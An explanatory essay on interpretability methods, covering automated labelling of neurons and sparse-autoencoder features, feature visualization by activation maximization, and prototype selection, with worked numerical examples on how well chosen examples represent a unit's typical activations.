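Reading examples by hand is too slow for a network with hundreds of thousands of units. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran tens of thousands of passages through the model and gave GPT-4 some of each neuron's strongest passages, along with the activation at each token. GPT-4 wrote a short label for what the neuron responds to. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only the label to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some further text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

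Both steps require a choice of passages. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a summary for a university class, reports that labels based on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly were better than labels based on random ones. Scoring on random passages was difficult because most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample contains few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which combines some of the most strongly activating passages with random ones. Scores were generally low on random passages and higher on the mixture, but neurons in layer 10 still averaged only 0.147 on the mixture. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, about 0.3 per cent of the 307,200 neurons. It took such a score to mean that the label accounts for most of the neuron's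 top-activating behaviour.

A correlation can be high even if a label fails on most of the class. Suppose a simplified test uses one activation per passage, and the label is "recipes". Five recipes have an activation of 10, five unrelated passages have an activation of 0, and the predictions based on the label match exactly, so the correlation is 1. If we add ten invoices with an activation of 3 and a predicted activation of 0, the correlation only falls to about 0.94, even though the label now misses ten of the fifteen activating passages. Strong activations affect the correlation most because they lie farthest from the average.

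### Examples from the whole range

Some of the low scores arise because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no short label can be right. Much later work has turned to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's internal state through many units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each unit corresponds to one concept.

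Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared ways of choosing examples for more than 500 SAE features. They showed a language model 40 short passages for each feature and had it write a label. They chose the passages from those that activated the feature most strongly, at random from all activating passages, or by stratified sampling, which takes a fixed number from each successive band of activation strength. They then scored each label on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strength, and 100 non-activating passages.

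The comparison used three tests. In detection, another language model is given the label and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. The embedding test converts the label and the passages into lists of numbers and measures how well their similarity separates activating from non-activating text. The table gives median scores. Guessing would produce a score of about 0.5.

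| Examples used to write the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest passages | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified by strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (label from an unrelated feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels written from the strongest passages scored worst on fuzzing and detection and best on embedding. The researchers also asked people to rate how well labels fitted passages, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.32 with embedding scores. The evidence therefore favours sampling from the whole range, but only modestly, because the differences between the medians are small and the middle half of the features spans about 0.2 points for each method.

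The differences between bands and between individual features are larger than the averages show. Labels based on the strongest passages were better at rejecting text that does not activate the feature, but their accuracy fell more steeply for weakly activating passages. One feature responded most strongly to the idea of a buffer, as in a physical barrier or a chemical solution, and the label based on its strongest passages described that idea. The feature responded more weakly to "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". A label based on the whole range covered these as well and scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrower label. For another feature, the strongest passages were clearly about food and leftovers, and the label based on them scored 0.89. The label based on random passages vaguely described tokens near prepositions and articles, and scored 0.54.

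This explains how a label can fit every top example and still fail on passages that activate the unit less strongly. Nothing in 40 passages about barriers would lead a language model to mention a television programme about a vampire slayer, and the prompt also calls for a concise label. When Paulo and colleagues had people write the labels instead, the scores were about the same, so a more capable writer would not necessarily supply the missing information, which has to come from other passages.

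The accuracy of a label also depends on the balance of the test. Half of the test passages activate the feature, but Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1 per cent of the data. Suppose that 100 passages in a collection of 100,000 activate a feature. A narrow label matches 50 of these and 1 per cent of the rest, while a broad label matches 80 of them and 10 per cent of the rest. On the balanced test, the broad label is 85 per cent accurate and the narrow one 74.5 per cent. In the full collection, however, the narrow label matches 1,049 passages, of which about 5 per cent activate the feature, and the broad one matches 10,070, of which 0.8 per cent do. For searching a large body of text, the narrowness of a label based on the top examples may therefore be more useful than the balanced test suggests.

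Similar evidence from image classifiers favours explaining the whole range of activations. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to judge which images showed the concept in a neuron's label. They compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two models, using 90 images per neuron and two workers per image. The best method was the only one designed to explain all activations rather than just the highest, and the researchers think this is probably why it did best. Other methods tended to produce overly specific labels. As in Paulo's comparison, testing across the whole range favours a method fitted to that range. This is appropriate if the label is meant to describe everything that activates the unit, but it doesn't settle whether a label should do that. Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that earlier crowdsourced evaluations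 typically used only the strongest inputs, so they could not have detected that labels were too specific.

Current tools mix the two approaches. On Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features, a language model writes some labels from the top activating tokens and texts. One of the site's scores is EleutherAI's fuzzing test, which samples activating text from different levels of strength. A reader can therefore find a label based on the strongest passages next to a score that covers weaker ones. The score would reveal that a label is too narrow, but not what the missing passages contain.

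Stratified sampling doesn't remove the dependence on the dataset seen in BERT. Paulo and colleagues obtained similar average scores for SAE features on two text collections, with medians of 0.74 and 0.76 on detection. This is encouraging, but neuron 221 also had an apparently good label in each collection. To rule out the same problem, a researcher would have to write a label using one collection and score it on another.

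### Two ways for a label to be wrong

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Let A be the set of passages that activate the feature and L the set that fit the label. As with the robins, the two fractions that matter are the class share, |A ∩ L| / |A|, and the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature, |A ∩ L| / |L|.

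Suppose 700 passages contain "don't stop", another 300 contain "won't stop", and 10,000 contain "stop" anywhere, including those 1,000. The labels compare as follows.

| Label | Activating text that fits the label | Labelled text that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | 10% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 70% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

To measure the first fraction, a researcher collects passages that activate the feature and checks whether they fit the label. The label "stop" passes this test perfectly. To measure the second, the researcher writes or collects passages that fit the label and checks whether they activate the feature. The label "stop after don't" passes this test perfectly, even though it leaves out 30 per cent of what the feature responds to. Labels that are too narrow in this way often come from top examples, since "don't stop"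 may just be the phrase that activates the feature most strongly.

To be fully correct, a label has to pass both tests. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this standard to the GPT-2 XL labels by checking whether neurons activate on all and only the text their labels describe. They also tested whether neurons affect the model's behaviour as their labels suggest. They called their findings "inauspicious" and found problems even with the 0.6 per cent of neurons that had the best-rated labels.

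These labels came from a 2023 system, and newer methods let a language model test its own ideas. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an AI agent propose competing labels for a unit, write prompts to distinguish between them and revise the labels based on the results. For the "stop" feature, such an agent could try "won't stop" and "please stop" and find that the feature responds only to the first. The agent's labels were better than labels written in a single attempt. But the agent can test only the possibilities it thinks of, and a list of top passages gives it no reason to think of "Buffy".

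Both fractions are hard to measure when a description is vague, because people and models may disagree about which passages fit it. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free-form labels with a structured language for describing patterns in text. The resulting descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent. A precise description makes it easier to count what belongs to L, but the researcher still has to choose which part of A to describe.

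### Similar text that leaves the unit inactive

If labelled text fails to activate a unit, either the label is wrong or the unit responds to only some of the relevant text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these possibilities by leaving out the label. They collected 15 activating passages for each SAE feature, consisting of the ten strongest and five others sampled in a way that favours strong activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar passages. For a feature that responds to watermelons, these would be new sentences about watermelons. The researchers define a feature's sensitivity as the fraction of the new passages that activate it. (Paulo and colleagues use "sensitivity" for something closer to the first fraction above, so the word can mean opposite things in neighbouring papers.)

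In an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, most of the tested features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Each of these 23 features failed to activate on at least eight of the ten new passages, although its examples and label suggested a clear concept.

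With only ten passages per feature, some of the 82 low results may be due to chance. If the passages were independent tests, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or lower about 15 per cent of the time, and 0.2 or lower less than 0.2 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore a much less likely explanation for most of the 23 features that scored that low.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1-mini's passages only seemed similar to the activating examples. To check this, the researchers asked people to compare 62 of the failed passages with real activating examples, without telling them which were which. The participants judged 79 per cent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83 per cent when the passage was itself another activating example. People could therefore barely distinguish the failed passages from text that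 activates the feature.

A label in ordinary language would probably not capture such a distinction either. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" responds to only some harmful requests, a researcher who uses it as a detector will miss the others and won't be able to tell from the top examples which ones. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to inputs that a more specific feature responds to instead. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because the SAE has a separate feature for algebra. The top examples for the mathematics feature would all be about mathematics, and a researcher could easily overlook the absence of algebra.

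Making SAEs larger appears to worsen the problem. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. These averages cover only features that were active at least 15 times in two million tokens and still responded to shortened versions of their own examples. The two requirements excluded 79 per cent of the features in the largest SAEs, and nobody knows how well the averages describe the excluded features. Tian and colleagues suspect that the features that met both requirements are simpler than most.

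### Meanings that change with strength

Leaving out weak activations misses cases, and those cases may also have a different subject from the strong ones. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran news articles with known topics (world affairs, sport, business and technology) through Llama 3.2 3B and recorded each neuron's activations separately by topic. For the neurons that responded most strongly, each topic's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution around its own average, with limited overlap between topics. One neuron might respond weakly to sport, moderately to technology and strongly to business.

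The researchers also read texts from different points in these distributions. Neuron 1525 was mainly associated with technology, and texts near the average were about microprocessors. Texts near the upper boundary mixed technology with business, as in an article about Wi-Fi subscription plans. Near the lower boundary, technology was mixed with sport in an article about a genetic change that produced mice or other "marathon racers" able to run for hours. A list of the texts that activated this neuron most strongly would have suggested the business of technology, which was not its central subject.

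This comparison of texts uses only a few examples from two neurons, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how common it is. The measurements of the distributions cover many more neurons, but the separation between topics was weaker for neurons that responded less strongly and, in GPT-2, in the early layers. The four news topics are also broad, so the averages may hide differences within each one.

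If a unit responds to several concepts, it may need several labels. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, describe a method that gives a unit more than one description when its activating texts involve several concepts. The method also scores how varied the concepts are and how well the descriptions fit. In tests on language models, its descriptions were more accurate than those of existing methods, most of which assume a single concept per unit. Similarly, *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to divide a neuron's most strongly activating texts into groups and label each group. This can separate two concepts that both produce strong responses, but it misses any concept that produces only weak ones.

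### The case for the strongest examples

Researchers have good reasons to keep using top examples. They are often the easiest to understand. Paulo's food feature was obvious from its strongest passages but hard to recognize in a random sample, and Bills and colleagues got better labels from top passages than from random ones. Weak activations may also include noise that a label shouldn't need to cover.

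Tests with a known answer give some support for this. Singh and colleagues developed SASC, a method that collects the short phrases that produce the strongest responses and has a language model summarise them. Atkinson and Feucht report that Singh's team tried it on artificial units whose response depends on how close a text is in meaning to a chosen phrase, and that SASC found the correct description for 88 per cent of them. Top examples worked well here because each unit responded to only one concept, and more strongly the closer a text came to it. If a real unit works the same way, its strongest examples are a good guide to the rest, but the buffer feature and neuron 1525 suggest that some units work differently.

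The other argument is that strong activations have more influence on what the model does. A typical network multiplies a unit's activation by fixed weights before passing it to the next part, so an activation of 10 contributes ten times as much as an activation of 1. The strongest inputs are useful for learning what the unit can do at full strength, particularly if the concern is a rare but serious failure.

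This holds for a single passage, but weak activations are far more common. Suppose again that 100,000 passages activate a unit, the top 20 with an activation of 10 and the rest with an activation of 1. If the effect on the output is proportional to activation, the top 20 account for about 0.2 per cent of the total effect (200 out of 100,180). Even if the effect grows with the square of the activation, they account for only about 2 per cent. In some image networks, a neuron's influence on the output does seem to be spread fairly evenly over all inputs rather than concentrated in the highest activations.

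Intervention experiments can test the argument directly by changing a unit's activation and measuring the effect on the output. In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, one SAE feature made the model produce words about reputation, but they found no simple description of the inputs that activate it. In the layer they studied, features whose labels described their inputs poorly tended to have slightly more explainable effects on the output. For a feature like the reputation one, neither the passages that activate it most strongly nor a stratified sample would be the best evidence of what it does.

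Haider and colleagues come closer to comparing different strengths. They aimed to stop the model from recognising one topic while leaving the others alone. For each topic, they calculated a range of activations around the average, then altered a neuron only when its activation fell within that range. This reduced the unintended damage to other topics by up to 25 percentage points compared with switching the neurons off entirely. Moderate activations evidently affect what the model can do, and activations at different strengths can serve different topics.

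The experiment did not measure how much of a neuron's total influence comes from its strongest activations. To find out, researchers could set a neuron to zero only when its activation is in the top tenth of its range, repeat this for each of the other tenths, and compare how much the model's output changes over a random sample of text. If most of the change came from the top tenth, researchers would have a good case for describing the neuron by that band, although 20 passages out of 100,000 would still be a tiny and unrepresentative part of that band.

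## Images generated to maximise a response

The inputs at the top of a ranking depend on the collection a researcher searches. Researchers who study image networks can instead generate a picture that produces a strong response. They call this technique activation maximization and its results feature visualizations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that the technique needs less computing power than running a large dataset through the network for every unit. It can also produce pictures unlike anything in the dataset.

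### From noise to a picture

The program starts with an image of random noise. It runs the image through the network, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. Then it repeats the process with the new image. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) took 2,560 steps. If a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and η is a small number that sets the size of a step, each step replaces x as follows:

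x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

The unit can be a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions in the image) or the score for a whole class such as "robin". *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that the search is only for a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. A very different image might activate the unit more, so the result can depend on the starting image.

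Raising the activation is not enough to produce a readable picture. Olah and colleagues found that the result is mostly fine-grained noise, which activates the unit strongly but doesn't occur in real life. The usual remedy is a penalty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the objective as

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

where x* is the image with the highest value of the expression in brackets. The first term rewards a strong response, and the second, R(x), takes points away from images that look unnatural. One common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is therefore high for noise.

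The weight of the penalty can change which image the program selects, even when the network stays the same. Suppose that a noisy image has an activation of 10 and a total variation of 8, while a smoother one has an activation of 7 and a total variation of 2. If the program subtracts the full total variation, the smoother image scores higher, with 5 against 2. If it subtracts only a quarter of the total variation, the noisy image scores higher, with 8 against 6.5.

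Penalties on noise also suppress real edges, so researchers combine them with other constraints. Olah and colleagues shift, rotate and resize the image at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after such changes. Researchers can also search only among images that a separate generator can produce. These look most like photographs, but it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what from the generator.

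Recent work uses much the same techniques. *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to SAE features, with total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes MaCo, a method that treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each frequency at the dataset average and changes only how the waves line up. A MaCo image therefore has average frequency strengths, but only because the designers set them that way. *A Distributional View* objects that handmade constraints can introduce outside biases, and proposes EnergyDPS to avoid them.

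### A picture from outside the class

When a program selects a photograph from a class, at least one member of the class has the property the photograph exemplifies, though the share of members that have it may be tiny. A generated picture doesn't guarantee this because it was never a member of the class.

Suppose that a picture generated for "robin" shows four reddish breasts and no beak, and that of the 1,000 images in the class, none has four reddish breasts, 700 have one, and 900 have some reddish feathers. Each description gives a different share of the class, and nothing in the picture indicates which description to use. The share that the picture represents is undefined until someone chooses a property that real images can have and finds which images in the class have it.

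Real feature visualizations can be just as hard to match with photographs. Nguyen and colleagues generated a picture for one neuron that seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the neuron most strongly included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so "something underwater" may describe the neuron better than anything visible in the picture.

A generated picture may not receive the label it is supposed to illustrate. Some of the pictures that Nguyen and colleagues generated for "grocery store" showed rows of produce, and the network was more confident in the labels "custard apple" or "fig" than in "grocery store". If the reference class is all images whose top label is "grocery store", these pictures are outside it.

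Enlarging the reference class to all possible images that the classifier would label "robin" would not solve the problem, because photographs would presumably be a tiny part of that class and a share of it would give a user almost no information about them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take about 10³⁶²'⁵⁰⁰ forms. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the space of possible images is so vast that a search can satisfy the objective with something unrecognisable.

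### Several pictures for one unit

A single picture can also suggest too narrow a property. For one channel, Olah and colleagues generated a picture with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel responds to the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several pictures at once, optimising them to differ from one another as well as to activate the channel. Some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, so the common element seemed to be fur. Photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

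The reward for being different is a diversity term. For each picture, the program makes a table G, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same places in the picture. This describes textures and shapes without recording where they are. The diversity term is

D = − Σ cos(Gᵢ, Gⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different pictures i and j, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tables are proportional to each other. The program maximises D together with the activations, so it gives up some activation in exchange for variety. For another channel, this produced several types of ball. For a third, it produced cats, foxes and cars.

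The term can also create differences that have nothing to do with the unit. Olah and colleagues warn that it can add unrelated details such as eyes, and they note that it didn't cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

Even if the generated pictures separated the types perfectly, they would not show how common each type is. Suppose a channel responds to 1,000 photographs, of which 970 show tennis balls and 10 each show footballs, golf balls and basketballs. A program that generates four pictures and penalises similarity will ideally return one of each type. It would do the same if each type appeared in 250 photographs. The user chooses the number of pictures, and the penalty discourages the repetition that would have shown that tennis balls were the majority.

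Nguyen and colleagues get variety from the starting images instead. For a class such as "bell pepper", they group all of the roughly 1,300 training images into ten clusters, using the network's internal responses. They average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and start the search from that blurred average rather than from noise. The results for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper on a white background, several yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. One result for "bow tie" shows cats wearing bow ties.

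This procedure gives some information about frequency, because every training image belongs to a cluster and the program could print the cluster's size beside the picture. A cluster of 260 images, for example, would be a fifth of the class. But the sizes depend on how many clusters the researchers choose. Nguyen and colleagues used the largest of the ten clusters to represent each class in some of their comparisons, and conceded that it might be large only because it had too little structure for the program to divide. For units inside the network, they clustered only the 1,000 images with the highest activations out of 50,000, which excluded types of image that activate a unit weakly.

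A picture may also fail to represent the cluster it started from. When the researchers started from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper, the search seemed to produce a whole pepper. They suggest that the network may never have learned to connect stuffing with bell peppers, that the two kinds of pepper may share too many details, or that whole peppers are so common that many starting points lead to them.

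There are two obstacles to estimating frequencies by starting from many random images and counting how often each variety appears, as that last suggestion might encourage one to do. First, Erhan and colleagues, who introduced activation maximization in 2009, found that different random starts usually led to the same picture, which would suggest a share of 100 per cent for one variety. Second, Olah and colleagues explain that the way a program represents an image, for example as pixels or as waves, can change which local maximum it reaches from a given start. So the counts could change even if the network and the photographs stayed the same.

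Random samples from a generative model of the class would be more informative. Olah and colleagues note that combining a class probability with a model of how likely each image is yields such a model. If it had learned the right proportions of tennis balls and footballs, random samples would show them in roughly those proportions. The image with the highest combined score would still show only one variety.

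### What people learn from the pictures

A generated picture does not stand for any particular share of a class, so researchers have tested whether it helps people predict how a unit responds to photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran two experiments, with 10 and 23 participants, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images for a channel in Inception V1, an image classifier from 2014, and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either photographs or pictures generated with Olah's method. In the fullest version, participants saw nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones.

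| Reference images | Generated | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine high and nine low, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One high, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

Participants without any reference images scored close to chance, so the generated pictures clearly helped. But photographs helped more, and people who used them were also more confident and, on average, 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. It also didn't matter much whether the researchers picked channels at random or chose ones whose pictures seemed easy to interpret.

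One objection is that the test favours photographs, since both the reference images and the correct answers came from the photographs with the highest activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural images. This is a good reply if the aim is to choose a method, but the test still doesn't cover typical members, because the correct answers were as extreme as the references.

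Olah and colleagues also claim that generated pictures separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. If the top photographs for a unit all show dogs on grass, a generated picture that contains only fur suggests that the grass is irrelevant. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking people to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's activation. People were right 68 per cent of the time with generated pictures and 60 per cent with no reference images. Other kinds of reference image worked about as well, so the experiment gives no sign that generated pictures are especially good at showing causes.

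In a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested less extreme photographs, using more than 1,900 people recruited online and 767 units from nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than generated pictures wherever the researchers compared the two. They had no generally accepted way to generate pictures for vision transformers, a newer type of network. They note that developers had tuned the generation method mainly for Inception V1 and for good-looking results, so they adjusted the most important settings for each network. Generated pictures were more useful for a network trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs than for its ordinary version, but photographs still did better.

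For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy with generated pictures fell close to chance, even though only 10,000 photographs in a collection of a million would have higher activations than those at the 99th percentile. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, and it kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers did not test generated pictures.

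This test would have been unfair if the highest activations had formed a separate group with a different subject from the rest. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found a single distribution that tapered off smoothly, so they expected the unit to respond to the same sort of thing across this range. The subject could still change gradually. Either way, a picture that barely helps people at the 99th percentile is unlikely to be a reliable guide to the middle of the distribution.

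### Whether the network processes them like photographs

Part of the reason may be that generated pictures affect the network differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compares, layer by layer, how Inception V1 responds to photographs and to pictures generated for its class scores. If a picture generated for "cat" represents cat photographs, it should activate many of the same units as they do in the layers before the final score.

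The researchers ranked the units in each layer by activation and measured how well the rankings for two images agreed. On their scale, 1 is the average agreement between photographs of the same class, and 0 is the average agreement between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the generated pictures scored about 0, so a picture generated for "cat" agreed with a photograph of a cat no better than a photograph of a pizza did. The agreement increased only in the last third.

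Some difference in the early layers is expected, because they respond to simple features such as colours and edges, and the generated pictures have unnatural colours. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but argue that layers responding to parts of objects should still show agreement. They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is strong for one method and one network. They recommend running the same comparison on other methods, but note that a good score would not prove a method trustworthy.

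Researchers have shown that someone with access to a network can change its feature visualizations into arbitrary pictures while leaving its accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged. An outside auditor therefore can't rely on these pictures to find out what a developer's network does.

Better pictures alone won't solve the problem. Suppose a unit's highest possible activation is 10, its lowest is 0, and one generated picture produces each. A unit with an activation of 9 for every photograph could have exactly the same two generated pictures as a unit with an activation of 1 for every photograph. A viewer who always predicts 5 will never be wrong by more than 5, and Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error unless the viewer knows a good deal more about the unit. Knowing that it belongs to a trained neural network is not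 enough. Even with the pictures, the viewer can't be sure whether a photograph's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it's compatible with the success of Borowski's participants. Real units may behave better than the worst case, but showing that requires real photographs.

### Typical members or exaggerated ones

Mann thinks feature visualizations stand for the typical members of a class, and she prefers them to photographs because they leave out most incidental properties. A picture built entirely from changes that raise the "robin" score should contain mostly things that affect the score. Olah's fur example supports her, since several generated pictures together led the researchers to a property that fitted the photographs. She acknowledges that pictures generated with few constraints can look surreal and that stronger constraints can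 bring back irrelevant properties.

This is a good argument about which property a picture exemplifies, but it doesn't show that the property is common in the class. A classifier learns to tell classes apart, so it can give great weight to a property that is rare in a class but even rarer elsewhere. Suppose 90 per cent of robin images and 45 per cent of other images show a branch, while 5 per cent of robin images and 0.05 per cent of other images show a metal ring on a bird's leg. The branch is then twice as common in robin images as in others, and the ring is 100 times as common. If a simple classifier scores an image by adding the natural logarithm of this ratio for each property it detects, a branch adds 0.7 and a ring adds 4.6. A picture generated to maximise the score will show the ring if it has room for only one of them, although 95 per cent of robin images have no ring. If it has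 room for both, it will show a combination found in only 4.5 per cent of robin images, assuming the two properties are independent within the class.

A generated image with a reddish breast would probably suit Mann better, because a reddish breast is both distinctive and common among robins. The image would look equally convincing either way.

Her choice of objective makes exaggeration more likely. She recommends maximising the final probability of the class, which also depends on the scores for all the other classes. Suppose "robin" scores 5 and the only alternative, "red-breasted flycatcher", scores 4. The standard formula gives "robin" a probability of about 73 per cent. Lowering the flycatcher's score to 0 raises this to more than 99 per cent, although the evidence for "robin" hasn't changed. Olah and colleagues warn that making the alternatives unlikely is often the easiest way to increase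 a probability, and they got better pictures by maximising the class score itself. A picture that maximises the probability may exaggerate whatever distinguishes a robin from a flycatcher.

The method's developers claim less than Mann does. The abstract of *Feature Visualization* calls the pictures "idealized examples", and the article says that optimisation generally gives just one extremely positive example, whereas a dataset contains the whole range of activations. Such a picture is typical only in that it shows a property strongly. To find out whether the property is also common, a researcher could describe it in words and look for it in photographs drawn at random from the class.

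## Prototypes and criticisms chosen to summarise a class

Random photographs show what is common in a class, but a viewer may need dozens of them. Prototype methods aim to give a similar overview with a handful. A program compares the members of a class with one another and keeps a few that together summarise the rest. It does not select for a strong response, so prototypes are more likely than top-ranked examples or a generated picture to represent ordinary members. How far this is true depends on what the designers mean by a summary.

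### Covering the class

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, start from three conditions. Every member of a class should have a prototype of its own class nearby, no member should have a prototype of another class nearby, and there should be as few prototypes as possible. "Nearby" means within a fixed distance ε, so each prototype covers the images in a ball of radius ε around it. Since the conditions conflict, the program looks for the prototypes that minimise

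(images left uncovered) + (wrong coverings) + λ × (number of prototypes)

where a wrong covering is an image of one class inside the ball of another class's prototype. The price of a prototype, λ, is usually so small that it only breaks ties.

The exact solution takes too long to find, so the program adds one prototype at a time. It scores each remaining image by the number of images of its own class that it would newly cover, minus λ and the number of images from other classes in its ball. It adds the image with the highest score and stops when no remaining image has a positive score.

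Bien and Tibshirani tried this on 7,291 handwritten digits from US postal codes. The first prototype was a "1" whose ball contained 986 of the 1,005 ones and four images of other digits. The version that labelled new digits most accurately had 3,372 prototypes, including only 7 of the 1,005 ones but 493 of the 1,194 zeros and 661 of the 731 twos, because people write a "1" in much the same way and vary more in the other digits. After the first 458 prototypes, each new one covered only one additional image, itself, so a prototype could stand for anything from 98 per cent of its class to a single image.

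The number of prototypes therefore reflects how varied the images are rather than how common each kind is. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 robin images show a perched bird and all fit inside one ball, while the other 100 show birds in flight and resemble neither the perched birds nor one another. The program will choose one perched bird and all 100 flying ones. Someone who took these 101 prototypes for a fair sample would think about 1 per cent of the class shows a perched bird, when the true share is 90 per cent.

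Bien and Tibshirani avoid this misreading by printing above each picture how many images it newly covers. For the first prototype of a class, dividing that number by the size of the class gives the share of the class within ε of the picture. For later prototypes, the result is only a lower bound on that share, because the number leaves out images that earlier prototypes already cover.

The second condition also keeps some members out of the summary. The program avoids choosing any "7" that looks too much like a "1", so images near the border between two classes may have no prototype. The chosen examples are clear, but a user trying to understand a classifier's mistakes needs the borderline cases. Bien and Tibshirani note that older methods, designed to shrink a dataset without losing accuracy, tend to keep the images at the border.

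### Matching the proportions of the class

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, take a different approach with a method called MMD-critic. The program chooses prototypes whose mix resembles the mix of the whole class. To compare the two, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which needs only a function k that gives the similarity of any two images. For a class X of n images and a set S of m prototypes, the squared discrepancy is

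MMD²(X, S) = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where the x's are members of the class and the z's are prototypes. In words, the program takes the average similarity within the class, subtracts twice the average similarity between the class and the prototypes, and adds the average similarity among the prototypes. Each average includes every image paired with itself. In journal-club slides that share the paper's title, Jitkrittum (2017) calls the second term relevancy and the third redundancy. Prototypes score well if they resemble many members of the class and do not repeat one another.

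Suppose a class has ten images, eight of type A and two of type B, and similarity is 1 between images of the same type and 0 between images of different types. The average similarity within the class is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. A single A prototype has an average similarity of 0.8 to the class, so the squared discrepancy is 0.68 − 2 × 0.8 + 1, or 0.08. Other choices give the following values.

| Prototypes | Squared discrepancy |
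|---|---|
| A | 0.08 |
| B | 1.28 |
| A, A | 0.08 |
| A, B | 0.18 |
| A, A, A | 0.08 |
| A, A, B | 0.036 |
| A, A, A, A, B | 0 |

A user who asks for one or two prototypes sees only type A. The minority first appears at the third prototype, and the match is exact at the fifth.

With two fully separate types, the formula reduces to 2(p − q)², where p is the share of type B in the class and q is its share among the prototypes. With m prototypes, q must be a multiple of 1/m, so including the first B reduces this value only when 1/m is less than 2p. A type that makes up 4 per cent of the class therefore does not appear until the thirteenth prototype, and one that makes up 1 per cent does not appear among the first 50.

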